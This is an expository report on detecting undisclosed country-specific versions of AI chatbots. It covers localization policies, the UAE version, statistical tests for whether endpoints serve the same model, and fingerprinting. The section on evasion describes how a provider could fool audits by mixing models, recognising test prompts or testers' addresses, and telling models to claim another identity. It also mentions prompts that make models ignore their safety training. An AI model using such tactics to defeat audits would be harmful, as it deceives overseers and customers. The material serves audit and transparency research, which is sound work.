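# Detecting undisclosed regional versions of AI models, system prompts and content policies

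## Where a chatbot's behaviour can differ between countries, and which differences have been announced

A chatbot such as ChatGPT consists of a language model and the software around it. The company that runs the service can change any part of that software for users in one country without changing the product's name. A regional variant is a version of an AI service whose weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), hidden instructions or content filters differ by the user's country or by the region whose servers handle the request. Companies have ordinary reasons to build such variants, since speech laws, privacy laws and school curricula differ from place to place, and some governments ask for AI that fits local language and custom.

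Companies announce some regional differences in their chatbots. To find the others, researchers, journalists and customers have to rely mostly on how the service behaves. They send the same questions from several countries and compare the answers, try to recover the hidden instructions, or inspect the traffic between the app and the company's servers. The work is hard because two answers to the same question can differ for many reasons unrelated to policy. For example, language models choose their words partly at random. Investigators benefit from first knowing which parts of the service can vary by region.

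### The path of a request

Suppose a user in Dubai types a question about notice periods in employment contracts into a chatbot's phone app. Most large services have some version of each step below, but the order varies between companies, and outsiders rarely know the exact arrangement.

Before the model processes a question, the company can usually tell the user's country from the network (IP) address, and it often has the billing address, phone number and language setting as well. It can use any of these to refuse service, switch off features or apply local terms. In its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) reserved a class of rules that it can vary with the product and with characteristics of the user, such as age. To find which signal causes a difference, a tester can change one signal and keep the others fixed. If the answers change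 when the tester keeps the same account but connects from abroad, the IP address matters. If they change only with an account registered abroad, the company is using the account's details. A VPN changes only the apparent network location, so a tester who relies on one can miss a variant that depends on the billing country.

A router then picks a data centre and sometimes a model. Servers in one region may run an older build, or use different chips whose rounding errors slightly change the model's wording. Routers can also split traffic, so that only some requests from a country reach an altered version. If 5 per cent of requests reach it, twenty test questions have about a 36 per cent chance of all missing it. Response times and the model identifiers that some services return can reveal this routing, as can a batch of answers that seems to mix two styles.

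The weights are the most expensive part of a chatbot to vary between countries. A company would normally fine-tune its global model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning tends to shift the probabilities of words even in answers to questions unrelated to those examples, so a tester can look for it with harmless prompts about cooking or arithmetic, without having to guess which political subject the company had in mind.

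An operator can change the system prompt, the text it places before the user's message and usually does not show, in minutes. Adding one paragraph for one country can change how the model handles a whole subject without changing its weights. OpenAI acknowledges in its Model Spec that even developers who pay for direct access to its models may not know that it has inserted such messages, or what they contain. A tester can sometimes get the model to repeat its system prompt, but sometimes the only trace is a recurring stock phrase. Regional differences can also be innocent. If the prompt has a slot for the user's location, answers will differ between countries even when the template is identical worldwide. A user in Dubai who asks about labour law, for example, should get an answer based on Emirati law.

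Filters are separate from the model's weights and check both requests and answers. They are part of what this report calls the policy layer, the rules that block, rewrite or redirect a request or an answer. If an input filter blocks a question, the model never receives it, and the user quickly gets a fixed reply or an error. Changing a few words may get the question through, which would be odd if the model itself were judging the request. Chinese chatbots, which operate under national content rules, are the best-known example of such filtering.

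If a question calls for recent information, the service may run a web search and give the model the results. Search engines rank pages differently by country, courts order some pages removed in one jurisdiction only, and some news sites block foreign visitors. The same model with the same instructions will then write a different answer because it received different material. This is one of the easier causes to check, because the cited pages differ and the difference between the answers should shrink or disappear when the tester turns search off.

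The output filter comes last and scans the model's answer. Many services display text as the model generates it, so the user can see half a paragraph appear before the filter replaces it with an apology. If the service holds the text back until the check is done, the user sees only a refusal, and nobody can tell from a single refusal whether the filter, the system prompt or the weights produced it.

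### Regional endpoints, cloud partners and consumer apps

People can also reach the same named model in several ways. The consumer app is the developer's own website or phone application, and a request made there may pass through every step described above. Other companies' software calls the model through an interface called an API, sending its requests to an address called an endpoint. These companies usually write their own instructions for the model and choose whether to turn on web search. A regional endpoint is tied by the provider to a particular part of the world, commonly for data protection or speed. Cloud partners, such as Amazon or Microsoft, serve another developer's model on their own platforms, and can add filters and adopt new versions on their own schedule.

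A tester who compares the consumer app in Dubai with the API in Boston has changed both the country and the means of access, so either could explain a difference in the answers. Using the same means of access in both countries avoids this problem. Comparing the app with the API within one country is also useful, because it gives an idea of how much variation the app's extra software produces when geography plays no part.

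### Storing or processing data in a country

A company that advertises keeping data in a customer's country may still use the same model there as elsewhere. OpenAI's help-centre article *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* distinguishes data residency, which determines where the company stores a customer's conversations and files, from inference residency, which determines where the graphics processors (GPUs) that compute the answers are located. In late August 2026 OpenAI offered storage in ten regions but local computation in only three: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A business in Japan could therefore have its chats stored in Japan with no guarantee that the answers were computed there.

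OpenAI notes that even with local computation, authentication, routing and the extraction of text from uploaded documents may take place elsewhere in the world, and that outside search providers handle the data they receive under their own terms. Neither service implies that the model's weights differ between regions, since a company can run copies of the same weights in Abu Dhabi and in Texas.

The UAE, however, is an exception. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* reports that OpenAI opened local storage there in November 2025 and added local computation later, for customers of its business and education plans. OpenAI's help-centre article lists what those customers give up. They can use only GPT-5.2, a limit that also applies to API requests computed in the UAE. They have no image generation, improved memory or search in OpenAI's own offline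 index, though online web search remains.

An older model with fewer tools could be enough to cause large, repeatable differences between the answers from one of these UAE workspaces and those from an American one. A tester might well mistake these differences for political tuning. OpenAI has published the explanation, but in a bullet list that few users will read. Administrators can see the configured region in the workspace settings, which are worth checking before running any statistical tests.

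### OpenAI's policy on localization

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, a statement of 6 February 2026, is the baseline for deliberate differences in content. OpenAI explained that most countries cannot build a frontier model and want to adapt an existing one. Through OpenAI for Countries, its programme for working with governments, it was exploring how to do this on top of a single global model. The only example it named was a pilot in Estonia of a version of ChatGPT for students that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. It was also exploring pilots with other countries, which it did not name. OpenAI did not say whether the Estonian adaptation was in the weights, the system prompt or course material that the model could consult, so a tester can learn from the announcement that a difference exists, but very little about where to look for it.

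The statement also sets limits. For every deployment, OpenAI promises to protect privacy and not to let its models enable severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance, or be used to manipulate people or erode participation in civic life. Further limits apply only where OpenAI serves consumers directly, as in ChatGPT. In those products, localization may affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires an omission, each response must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI also promised to mark anything it adds.

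This last promise is unusually helpful to outside testers because it gives them something to check. If ChatGPT consistently leaves out a fact in one country without showing a notice, then either OpenAI has broken its policy or the omission has some cause other than law. Collecting the notices from many countries would also show which legal restrictions OpenAI says it applies in each.

The rule about tone is harder to apply. Missing facts are fairly easy to count, but an answer can contain every relevant fact and still leave a different impression by putting the government's account first and the critics' in a subordinate clause. Reasonable readers will disagree about whether that is a matter of tone or balance, so a tester needs to settle the scoring rules before seeing any answers.

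OpenAI's promises about localization do not cover every case. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that localization should never override the document's binding rules, "except as it relates to legal compliance". It also encouraged, but did not require, API developers and the administrators of organizational ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer principles. The Estonian pilot uses ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions, which looks very much like an organizational subscription. If so, the only localized version that OpenAI named in February falls outside its strictest rules, and a missing notice on an Estonian student's screen would not by itself show that OpenAI had broken a promise. None of this is evidence of a problem with the pilot.

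### Whether the commitments survived the 2026 rewrite

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) committed the company never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, which covers the easiest way to build a regional variant. A much larger revision followed on 29 October with OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganized the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and honesty and transparency.

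OpenAI's commitments on localization appear to have survived the update to its Model Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) worked from a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts and found the "red-line principles" unchanged. OpenAI had listed both its limits for all deployments and its consumer promises on transparency and localization under that heading. The objectivity rule also seems to have survived. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that style should adapt to each user's language and culture, but kept objectivity as a firmer requirement. Users and developers may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it guesses they would like to hear it. In one of the new examples that Mowshowitz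 reproduces, a user once mentioned being a committed Democrat, and a slanted summary of a Supreme Court decision counts as a bad answer. One can infer from this example that a model also should not slant its answer because the user seems to be in Riyadh or Budapest.

OpenAI promised in its February statement to mark omissions in each response. The red-line section of the 2025 Spec makes only a looser commitment to further transparency when the company adapts behaviour in significant ways, for instance because of local laws. An unchanged red-line section therefore does not show whether OpenAI still holds itself to the stricter promise. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* also reported that OpenAI concedes its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so a departure from it may be a training failure rather than a policy.

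### The version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its February statement, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, on a ChatGPT fine-tuned for the country (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the government's use. Unnamed sources said it would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. A single unnamed source, who had worked on the project, said the Emirati side hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

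Ordinary users in the UAE were to keep the global ChatGPT, but OpenAI planned to restrict what Emirati law prohibits and to tell users when a restriction applied. This plan fits the February statement well, but the government version fits less easily. If that version is an institutional product that OpenAI does not offer directly to consumers, the rule about facts and tone does not clearly apply to it, and the relevant limit becomes the general rule against manipulation. The published rules do not settle whether a chatbot tuned to a ruler's political line breaches that limit as soon as officials use it to answer the public, or whether a government may choose the voice of its own software.

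It is unclear what has become of the project, but OpenAI's business in the country has grown. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reported that the emirate signed a series of agreements with the company in November 2026, after Abu Dhabi's crown prince met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The agreements involve GPT models running on processors in the UAE, but the location of the processors does not show whether those models carry the tuning that Albergotti described.

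### What "undisclosed" means

A difference counts as undisclosed here if the developer has not stated it in any public document or in the service itself. Establishing this requires checking documents as well as outputs. The documents include help pages, terms of service, release notes, and any system prompts the developer publishes or is legally required to reveal. Anyone who calls a difference undisclosed also has to give the date of the check, because companies edit these pages without notice.

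Regional differences can be announced, documented but obscure, deliberate but unannounced, or accidental. OpenAI announced the Estonian pilot in a public statement. The restriction of UAE-based computation to GPT-5.2 is documented but obscure, so a user could be surprised by it, although the company has not concealed it. A deliberate but unannounced difference would be, for example, a system prompt instruction to avoid the subject of an election with users in one country, with no notice on the screen or mention in any document. A difference is accidental if nobody decided that the country should get different answers, as when a server cluster misses an update or a filter trained mostly on English makes mistakes on Estonian.

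The UAE government version is a borderline case of disclosure. The press reported the project in February, and OpenAI officials discussed it with a journalist, but the company's own statement of the same day does not mention the UAE. Under the strict definition, a press report does not count as disclosure by the developer.

The hardest distinction to make from outside is between deliberate and accidental differences, because both can produce the same answers. A difference is more likely to be deliberate if it covers exactly the subjects a local law prohibits and persists through several model updates, and more likely to be a fault if it affects random subjects and disappears within a week. This evidence is circumstantial, and only a recovered instruction or an admission from the company would settle the question.

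### Null hypothesis, false alarms and power

Models answer partly at random, so one pair of differing answers proves almost nothing about whether two services differ. Testers therefore repeat each question many times and start by assuming that the services do not differ, which is called the null hypothesis. They calculate how unlikely their results would be if that were true, and reject the hypothesis only if the results are less likely than a threshold set in advance.

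The false-alarm rate is the probability of finding a difference where there is none, and researchers commonly set it at 5 per cent. Power is the probability of detecting a difference that does exist. Suppose a chatbot refuses a certain question 10 per cent of the time in one country and 20 per cent in another. With 100 attempts from each country and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a standard comparison of the two refusal rates has a power of roughly one half, so a tester would miss the difference about half the time. With 200 attempts from each country, the power rises to about 80 per cent. Readers therefore need to know a study's power to judge a finding of no difference.

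A tester who tries fifty separate questions, each at the 5 per cent level, has about a 92 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the questions are independent, and could easily publish the one striking result and leave out the other forty-nine. Testers usually guard against this by requiring stronger evidence for each question or by confirming the striking result with fresh data. They can also run the whole procedure on two batches of answers from the same country, where any "regional difference" it finds must be spurious.

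If the null hypothesis is that two services behave identically in every respect, a tester with enough samples will reject it almost everywhere, because different chips and software versions are enough to shift a few probabilities. A more useful null, which statisticians call composite, allows for the whole range of legitimate ways to serve the same model. It is harder to test because the tester has to decide how much variation ordinary engineering can explain before calling the rest a regional variant.

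## Statistical tests of whether two endpoints serve the same model

Researchers developed statistical tests of AI endpoints mainly to catch overcharging. Many companies sell access to the same open-weights model, one whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run it. A company can cut its costs by quietly serving a smaller or cruder model under the same name, which researchers call model substitution. Detecting a regional variant is much the same statistical problem. The tester collects answers from two endpoints and uses a two-sample test to judge whether a single source could plausibly have produced both sets.

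### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a procedure that later researchers have built on or tried to outperform. The tester first chooses a list of prompts and fixes settings such as the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. The tester then sends an endpoint a prompt drawn at random from the list, records the prompt and answer as a pair, and repeats this until there are N pairs from each endpoint. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the first endpoint gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same for the second. The null hypothesis is that P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt on the list and every possible answer. This covers wording as well as content, so two endpoints that always gave the same facts in different words would violate it.

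Counting how often each answer appears is of little use because there are too many possible answers. Meta's Llama 3 chooses each token (a word or a piece of one) from a vocabulary of 128,256, which allows about 10^255 different answers of 50 tokens. Two samples from the same model might not have a single answer in common. Gao and colleagues therefore needed a measure that includes partial resemblance. They compared several and preferred the Hamming kernel, which is the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Answers to different prompts score zero.

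From these similarity scores the tester estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions:

MMD = (average similarity within sample A) + (average similarity within sample B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

The averages within each sample leave out comparisons of an answer with itself. If the endpoints are identical, answers from A resemble answers from B about as closely as answers from the same endpoint resemble each other, so the estimate is near zero and sometimes slightly negative.

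To judge whether an MMD is too large to be chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the pooled answers, split them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculate the MMD. The permutation p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original. A tester who can run the reference model can instead draw pairs of samples from it and calculate how large the MMD between them usually is. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods had similar power.

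### A toy case

Suppose a tester sends the same prompt twice to each of two regions. Region A returns "yes it is" and "yes it was", and region B returns "no it is" and "no it was". A reader would probably see this as a complete reversal.

If each word counts as one token, the two answers from A match in two of their three positions, and so do the two from B. Between the regions, "yes it is" matches "no it is" in two positions and "no it was" in one, while "yes it was" matches "no it is" in one position and "no it was" in two. The average between regions is therefore 1.5, and the statistic is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.

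There are three ways to split four answers into two pairs. The real split gives a test statistic of 1. Pairing the two "is" answers and the two "was" answers also gives 1, because the last word divides the answers into two pairs just as the first word does. The remaining split gives −2. Two of the three splits, including the real one, give at least 1, so the p-value is 2/3 and the test provides no good evidence that the endpoints serve different models. No set of four answers could provide it, because the real split always counts towards the total and the p-value therefore cannot fall below 1/3.

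If each region returns each of its two answers three times, there are 462 ways to split the twelve answers into two groups of six. Only two of these splits, including the real one, score as high as the real split, so the p-value falls to about 0.4 per cent. The difference between the regions is unchanged, but the tester now has enough answers to detect it.

The Hamming kernel also misses some differences no matter how many answers are collected. It depends on how often each token appears at each position, but not on which tokens appear together. If region A answered "taxes rose" half the time and "wages fell" the other half, while region B split its answers between "taxes fell" and "wages rose", the true MMD would be zero. Gao and colleagues accepted this weakness because the kernels that can in principle detect every difference need far more samples. Differences between longer answers seldom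 cancel out so exactly, but a tester interested in political content should still read some of the answers.

### What the test detected in simulations

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power on pairs of models known to be different. They used 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article in one of five languages with an instruction to continue it, and kept up to 50 tokens of each answer. Some of the altered models were quantized, meaning their weights had been rounded to save memory, and others carried a watermark, a statistical signature in the choice of words. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, or 250 from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

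Results varied widely around that median. The test detected 8-bit rounding of the smallest Llama 3 model 79 per cent of the time, but that of the equivalent Llama 3.1 model only 8 per cent of the time, hardly better than the false-alarm rate. Results also varied with the language of the prompts. In one set of experiments, the power against 8-bit rounding was 11 per cent with English prompts alone and 100 per cent with French or Spanish prompts alone. A tester looking for regional variants would do well to use several languages, and the same ones in every region.

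The finding most relevant to regional variants is that Gao and colleagues' test can often detect fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 1,000 examples and ran the test after each pass through them. After the first pass, which took only 42 small updates to the weights, the test detected the change more than half the time. This held even when the training data was all computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. If the same is true of much larger models, harmless prompts should often be enough to reveal a regional variant made by fine-tuning.

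The test is just as sensitive to differences that don't matter in a regional audit, such as temperature. Changing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 made the endpoints distinguishable every time. If one region's servers use a different default temperature and the tester cannot override it, the test will report a difference between two copies of the same weights.

### The audit of Llama endpoints in summer 2024

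Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, that offered four Llama models. Companies commonly run Meta's published weights at half precision (16 bits per number instead of 32), which is generally considered legitimate. The researchers therefore used a composite null hypothesis, under which either precision counted as genuine. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed significantly from those of both the full-precision and half-precision models.

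This rule keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1 per cent, the level Gao and colleagues chose. If an endpoint serves the full-precision model, the test against that model gives a false alarm at most 1 per cent of the time, and requiring a second test to fail as well cannot raise that rate. The rule also lowers the test's power. Under the composite null, the test detected the watermarked version of the smallest Llama 3 on the Wikipedia prompts 30 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent in the simpler comparison, though part of that drop comes from the stricter threshold.

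Even so, 11 of the 31 endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, all four of Amazon Bedrock's, two of Groq's and one of Fireworks'. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. The Perplexity version's answers were also noticeably less varied than the original's. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that would affect the answers. One was Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Liang co-founded the company, as the paper states.

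These results are from the summer of 2024, and the companies may have changed their software many times since. A failed test also doesn't show why two endpoints differ, since the cause could be deliberate cost-cutting, a wrongly implemented setting or a hidden system prompt. But the results do show that endpoints with the same model name differ fairly often, so a tester should be slow to treat a difference between Dubai and Boston as a sign of political tuning.

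### The rank-based uniformity test

Model Equality Testing requires sending the same prompt several times, which costs money and looks odd in a company's logs. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending each prompt to the suspect endpoint only once. To compensate, the tester runs a genuine copy of the model locally and generates 100 answers to the same prompt.

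The tester then scores every answer. At each position, the local model ranks all the tokens in its vocabulary from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. An answer made of predictable words has a low score. Next, the tester ranks the endpoint's answer among the 100 local ones by score. If it scores higher than 30 of them, its rank is 0.30. The tester breaks ties at random.

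If the endpoint serves the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the local ranking. Over 100 prompts, about ten of the ranks should fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. If the endpoint uses a different model or a hidden prompt, its answers will tend to look unusual to the local copy and the ranks will bunch up, often near 1. Zhu and colleagues measured the bunching with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. For n ranks sorted from lowest to highest, it is

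ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²

where r(i) is the i-th lowest rank and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where that rank would be if they were all perfectly evenly spaced. A large value means that the ranks are far from even.

Hidden system prompts were among the easiest changes to detect. Zhu and colleagues gave two open models three prompts designed to make them ignore their safety training, and varied the share of answers that came from the altered version. They summarized each test's power across these shares in a score between 0 and 1. The rank-based test scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and Model Equality Testing between 0.75 and 0.82. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit rounding, with scores below 0.16 on all three models tried. The system prompt results are encouraging for regional audits, but those prompts were instructions to adopt an entirely new personality. An instruction to avoid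 one opposition politician would leave most answers unchanged.

The rank-based test was also less sensitive to formatting. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on a commercial endpoint, they detected a difference in every trial with Model Equality Testing, but in only 19 per cent of trials with the rank-based test. The endpoint seemed to be dropping the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character one place to the left, so hardly any positions matched. When they put the space back, the rejection rate of Model Equality Testing fell to 21 per cent. A regional app that opened every answer with a greeting could similarly make the same model look completely different.

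### API-TAIL and a wider composite null

Besides choosing between two levels of precision, honest companies set their own temperatures, add penalties that discourage the model from repeating itself, and insert default system prompts, and they mostly do not document any of this. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether a company sends only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. Its null hypothesis allows for the variation among honest companies by treating an endpoint as honest if its answers fit any one of 16 to 19 legitimate setups.

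The test begins by scoring each answer. The tester runs the claimed model locally and looks up the probability it would have given to each token in the answer. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of that probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. The model's probabilities also determine how much surprisal to expect at each position and how much it should vary. Adding these up over the whole answer gives a standardized score:

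z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ √(sum of the variances)

If the model's probabilities imply an expected total surprisal of 40 with a standard deviation of 5, an answer with a total surprisal of 58 scores (58 − 40) / 5 = 3.6.

If an endpoint served the claimed model at a high temperature, nearly all its answers would look surprising. The tester therefore recalculates the scores at 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and keeps the temperature at which the batch's total score is closest to zero. This temperature alignment removes a shift that all the answers share, but if 20 of 200 answers came from another model, many of those 20 should still stand out.

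Finally, the tester counts the answers that score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, about one answer in 740 would do so. Real setups produce more, especially setups with repetition penalties. For each setup in their pool, Mei and colleagues simulated honest audits and found the count that no more than 5 per cent of those audits exceeded. They used the highest of these counts as the threshold, which was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

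They checked the false-alarm rate on 26 commercial endpoints, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it, both open-weights models. They assumed these endpoints were honest, based on the companies' documentation and a short check that the temperature setting worked. To measure power, they mixed real answers from cheaper models with answers they had generated with the genuine model. The table gives the results for audits of 200 requests, 10 per cent of which the substitute answered.

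| Claimed model | Longest answer | Highest false-alarm rate at any honest endpoint | Main substitute | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 tokens | 3.5% | Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 400 tokens | 0.2% | Qwen3.6-27B | 69% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 30 tokens | 0.3% | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 400 tokens | 6.9% | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 100% |

The median power was 99 per cent across all 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length. When Mei and colleagues adapted Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test to the same pool of setups, neither detected the main substitutes at all in the short-answer audits. The comparison is not quite fair, because neither test was designed for these conditions, but it does show how much power a test can lose under a broad composite null.

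API-TAIL failed badly against the older Qwen3.6-27B when the model came from its developer's own platform and gave long answers. The test's power never rose above 7 per cent, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. The main substitute in the table was the same model from another provider, and the test caught it 69 per cent of the time. How a company serves a model can therefore matter as much to the test as which model it is.

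The choice of setups in the pool also determines what counts as a false alarm. If the pool had not included setups with repetition penalties, API-TAIL would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27 per cent of short-answer audits.

### When the legitimate variation is what the tester wants to find

One of the setups in API-TAIL's pool has a default system prompt. This makes sense for a customer who wants to know whether a company is serving the model it charges for, because adding a few instructions does not turn that model into a cheaper one. But a regional auditor may be looking for those instructions, and to that extent API-TAIL is designed to ignore regional variants.

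In practice, some system prompts still cause an endpoint to fail the test. One Qwen endpoint, whose operator openly adds its own prompt, failed 79 per cent of the short-answer audits and 99 per cent of the long-answer ones. Mei and colleagues had kept it separate from the 26 honest endpoints. Its prompt evidently changed the answers in ways that the default prompt in the pool did not cover. A tester cannot know in advance whether a regional prompt would also cause an endpoint to fail.

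Narrow rules are a more serious problem. Suppose a regional prompt affects only questions about one border dispute, and four of the 200 test prompts touch on it. Even if all four answers scored above 3, they could not exceed the lowest threshold on their own. Broad rules can also go undetected. An instruction that made every answer slightly blander would shift the whole batch, and temperature alignment would remove at least part of that shift.

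Removing system prompts from the pool would not solve this, because a company that puts the same harmless instructions before every conversation worldwide would then fail the test in every country. The regional auditor wants to reject only what the company does in a single country, and the simplest way to do that is to compare the countries with each other.

### Using one region as the reference for another

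Outside testers cannot use the rank-based test or API-TAIL on closed models, because both require a local copy of the weights, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish those of their main models. That leaves Model Equality Testing, which needs only samples, so samples from one region can serve as the reference for another. Similarly, Gao and colleagues could not run the largest Llama 3.1 model because it was too big, so they measured the distances between four companies' endpoints.

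*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cheaper test of this kind for checking resellers against a developer's official endpoint. The tester asks five very simple questions, such as picking a number or a colour from a list, 50 times each. Models have stable and distinctive preferences in such choices. For each question, a chi-squared test compares how often the two endpoints gave each answer. Miao and colleagues tried every pairing of 16 recent models, including closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the test clearly detected nearly all the substitutions. For the four models whose costs they calculated, an audit cost less than five US cents, excluding the reference answers, which the tester can reuse.

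Their way of combining the five results would suit regional audits well. They convert each p-value to tan[π(0.5 − p)], take the average T, and convert it back with p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π. If one question gives a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.0005, which is still highly significant. The MMD averages over prompts, so if a regional rule changes the answers to only one prompt in 25, its effect is divided by 25 and the tester may well miss it. A sensible design would therefore test politically sensitive prompts separately from neutral ones.

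Neither method can identify the cause of a difference. Miao and colleagues found that configuration changes can lead to a finding that two endpoints differ even when they serve the same model, and they note that web search or other tools could have the same effect. The UAE workspaces limited to GPT-5.2, for example, would fail the test at once if compared with American workspaces running a newer model.

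A comparison of two regions also cannot show which of them has the altered version, and if the company has altered both in the same way, they will pass the test. A third region helps with the first problem, and more regions give the tester something like a composite null for a closed model. The tester can measure how far apart the regions usually are and check whether the suspect one is unusually far from the rest. But if six regions differ only by chance, each has a one-in-six probability of being the furthest from the others, so it is weak evidence if Dubai is the furthest. To reach the usual 5 per cent level this way, the tester would need at least 20 regions.

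Timing can also cause false alarms. The standard template for Llama 3.1 puts the current date before the conversation, and Gao and colleagues had to use prompt token counts to check whether the companies they tested were using it. Chatbots commonly receive the date, and if it follows local time, a tester who queries Tokyo and Los Angeles at the same moment will often send two different prompts.

A pass does not clear the company either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers of closed models, cautions that failing to reject the null does not prove that a seller serves the model it advertises, because the test covers only the prompts and samples in it. In a regional audit, a pass on Wikipedia fragments is decent evidence that the company is not serving a heavily fine-tuned regional model, but almost no evidence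 about a filter that acts only on a dissident's name.

### How a company could evade the tests

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied what a company could do if it expected to be tested, such as mixing models. Cai and colleagues combined answers from large Llama models with answers from their 8-bit versions and ran Model Equality Testing on the mixture. When the 8-bit version supplied 20 per cent of the answers, the test's power fell to about 5 per cent, the same as its false-alarm rate. API-TAIL is partly a response to this weakness.

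A company can also try to recognize test queries, such as by matching them against well-known benchmarks, and send only those to the genuine model. Any method that repeats a fixed set of prompts is vulnerable to this. Miao and colleagues' five questions, asked 50 times each, would be easy to spot. The rank-based test asks ordinary questions from real conversations, each only once, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try it against a company trying to detect it.

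The company can withhold information too. Some APIs return the probability of each token, which Cai and colleagues considered the strongest evidence available from software, but a company can switch this feature off. If it does not disclose the temperature it uses, it can blame that setting for a poor benchmark score. It can also instruct a model to claim another identity. Cai and colleagues told three models from other developers that they were Llama, made by Meta, which made asking a model what it is much less useful.

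Cai and colleagues also found problems that arise even when a provider is honest. They sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and ran the same models themselves, with the temperature set so that the model should always choose the most likely token. The services' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own runs. Software differences can also be large enough to make the MMD test give wrong results. Cai and colleagues concluded that no method based on software alone works reliably against a determined company, and suggested using secure hardware for stronger proof.

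A company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model to save money has different incentives from one that hides a regional policy. The second company would find it less attractive to mix the two versions by diverting only some requests. Diverting even one request in five saves money, but censoring only one in five would leave most of the targeted answers unchanged. The greater danger is that the company recognizes the tester. Besides looking for familiar prompts, it could check whether a request comes from a VPN or a data centre and serve the global version to those addresses, so the tester would be comparing the global version with itself.

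## Fingerprints that identify the model behind a service

A two-sample test can show that answers in Dubai and Boston come from different sources, but not what those sources are. Fingerprinting can sometimes identify them. A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's answers that distinguishes it from other models. Investigators collect the fingerprints of many known models in a library, question the unidentified service and look for the closest match. The match gives them a possible identity to check. For example, if the service in Dubai matches a version that the developer retired elsewhere six months ago, a delayed update is a likelier explanation than political tuning.

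The library also limits which models fingerprinting can identify. A closed-set method always picks a model from its library, so it will misidentify any model missing from it. Open-set methods can instead report that no model in the library matches.

### Asking a model its name

The simplest approach is to ask the chatbot what it is, but the answer is weak evidence. Many models misidentify themselves even when no operator has told them to use another identity, often because their training data includes text written by other chatbots. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that only a few of the 42 models it studied could correctly state their name or origin, and those usually gave only the name of their model family. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini said it was GPT-4.

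Newer models still sometimes give the wrong name when asked what they are. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 190 models that were asked short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages, with no system prompt. About 60 per cent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but only about 8 per cent of all answers were wrong, and the median model was wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. An earlier survey, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, found the problem in 36 of 102 models.

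These errors can look like a regional difference because they depend on the language of the question. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models often gave them in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. A tester who asked Claude in English from London and in Chinese from Singapore might conclude that Anthropic was serving another company's model in Singapore. Keeping the language fixed may not be enough to prevent such mistakes, because Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often through Google's cloud than through Anthropic's own API or Amazon's cloud. The post does not establish why.

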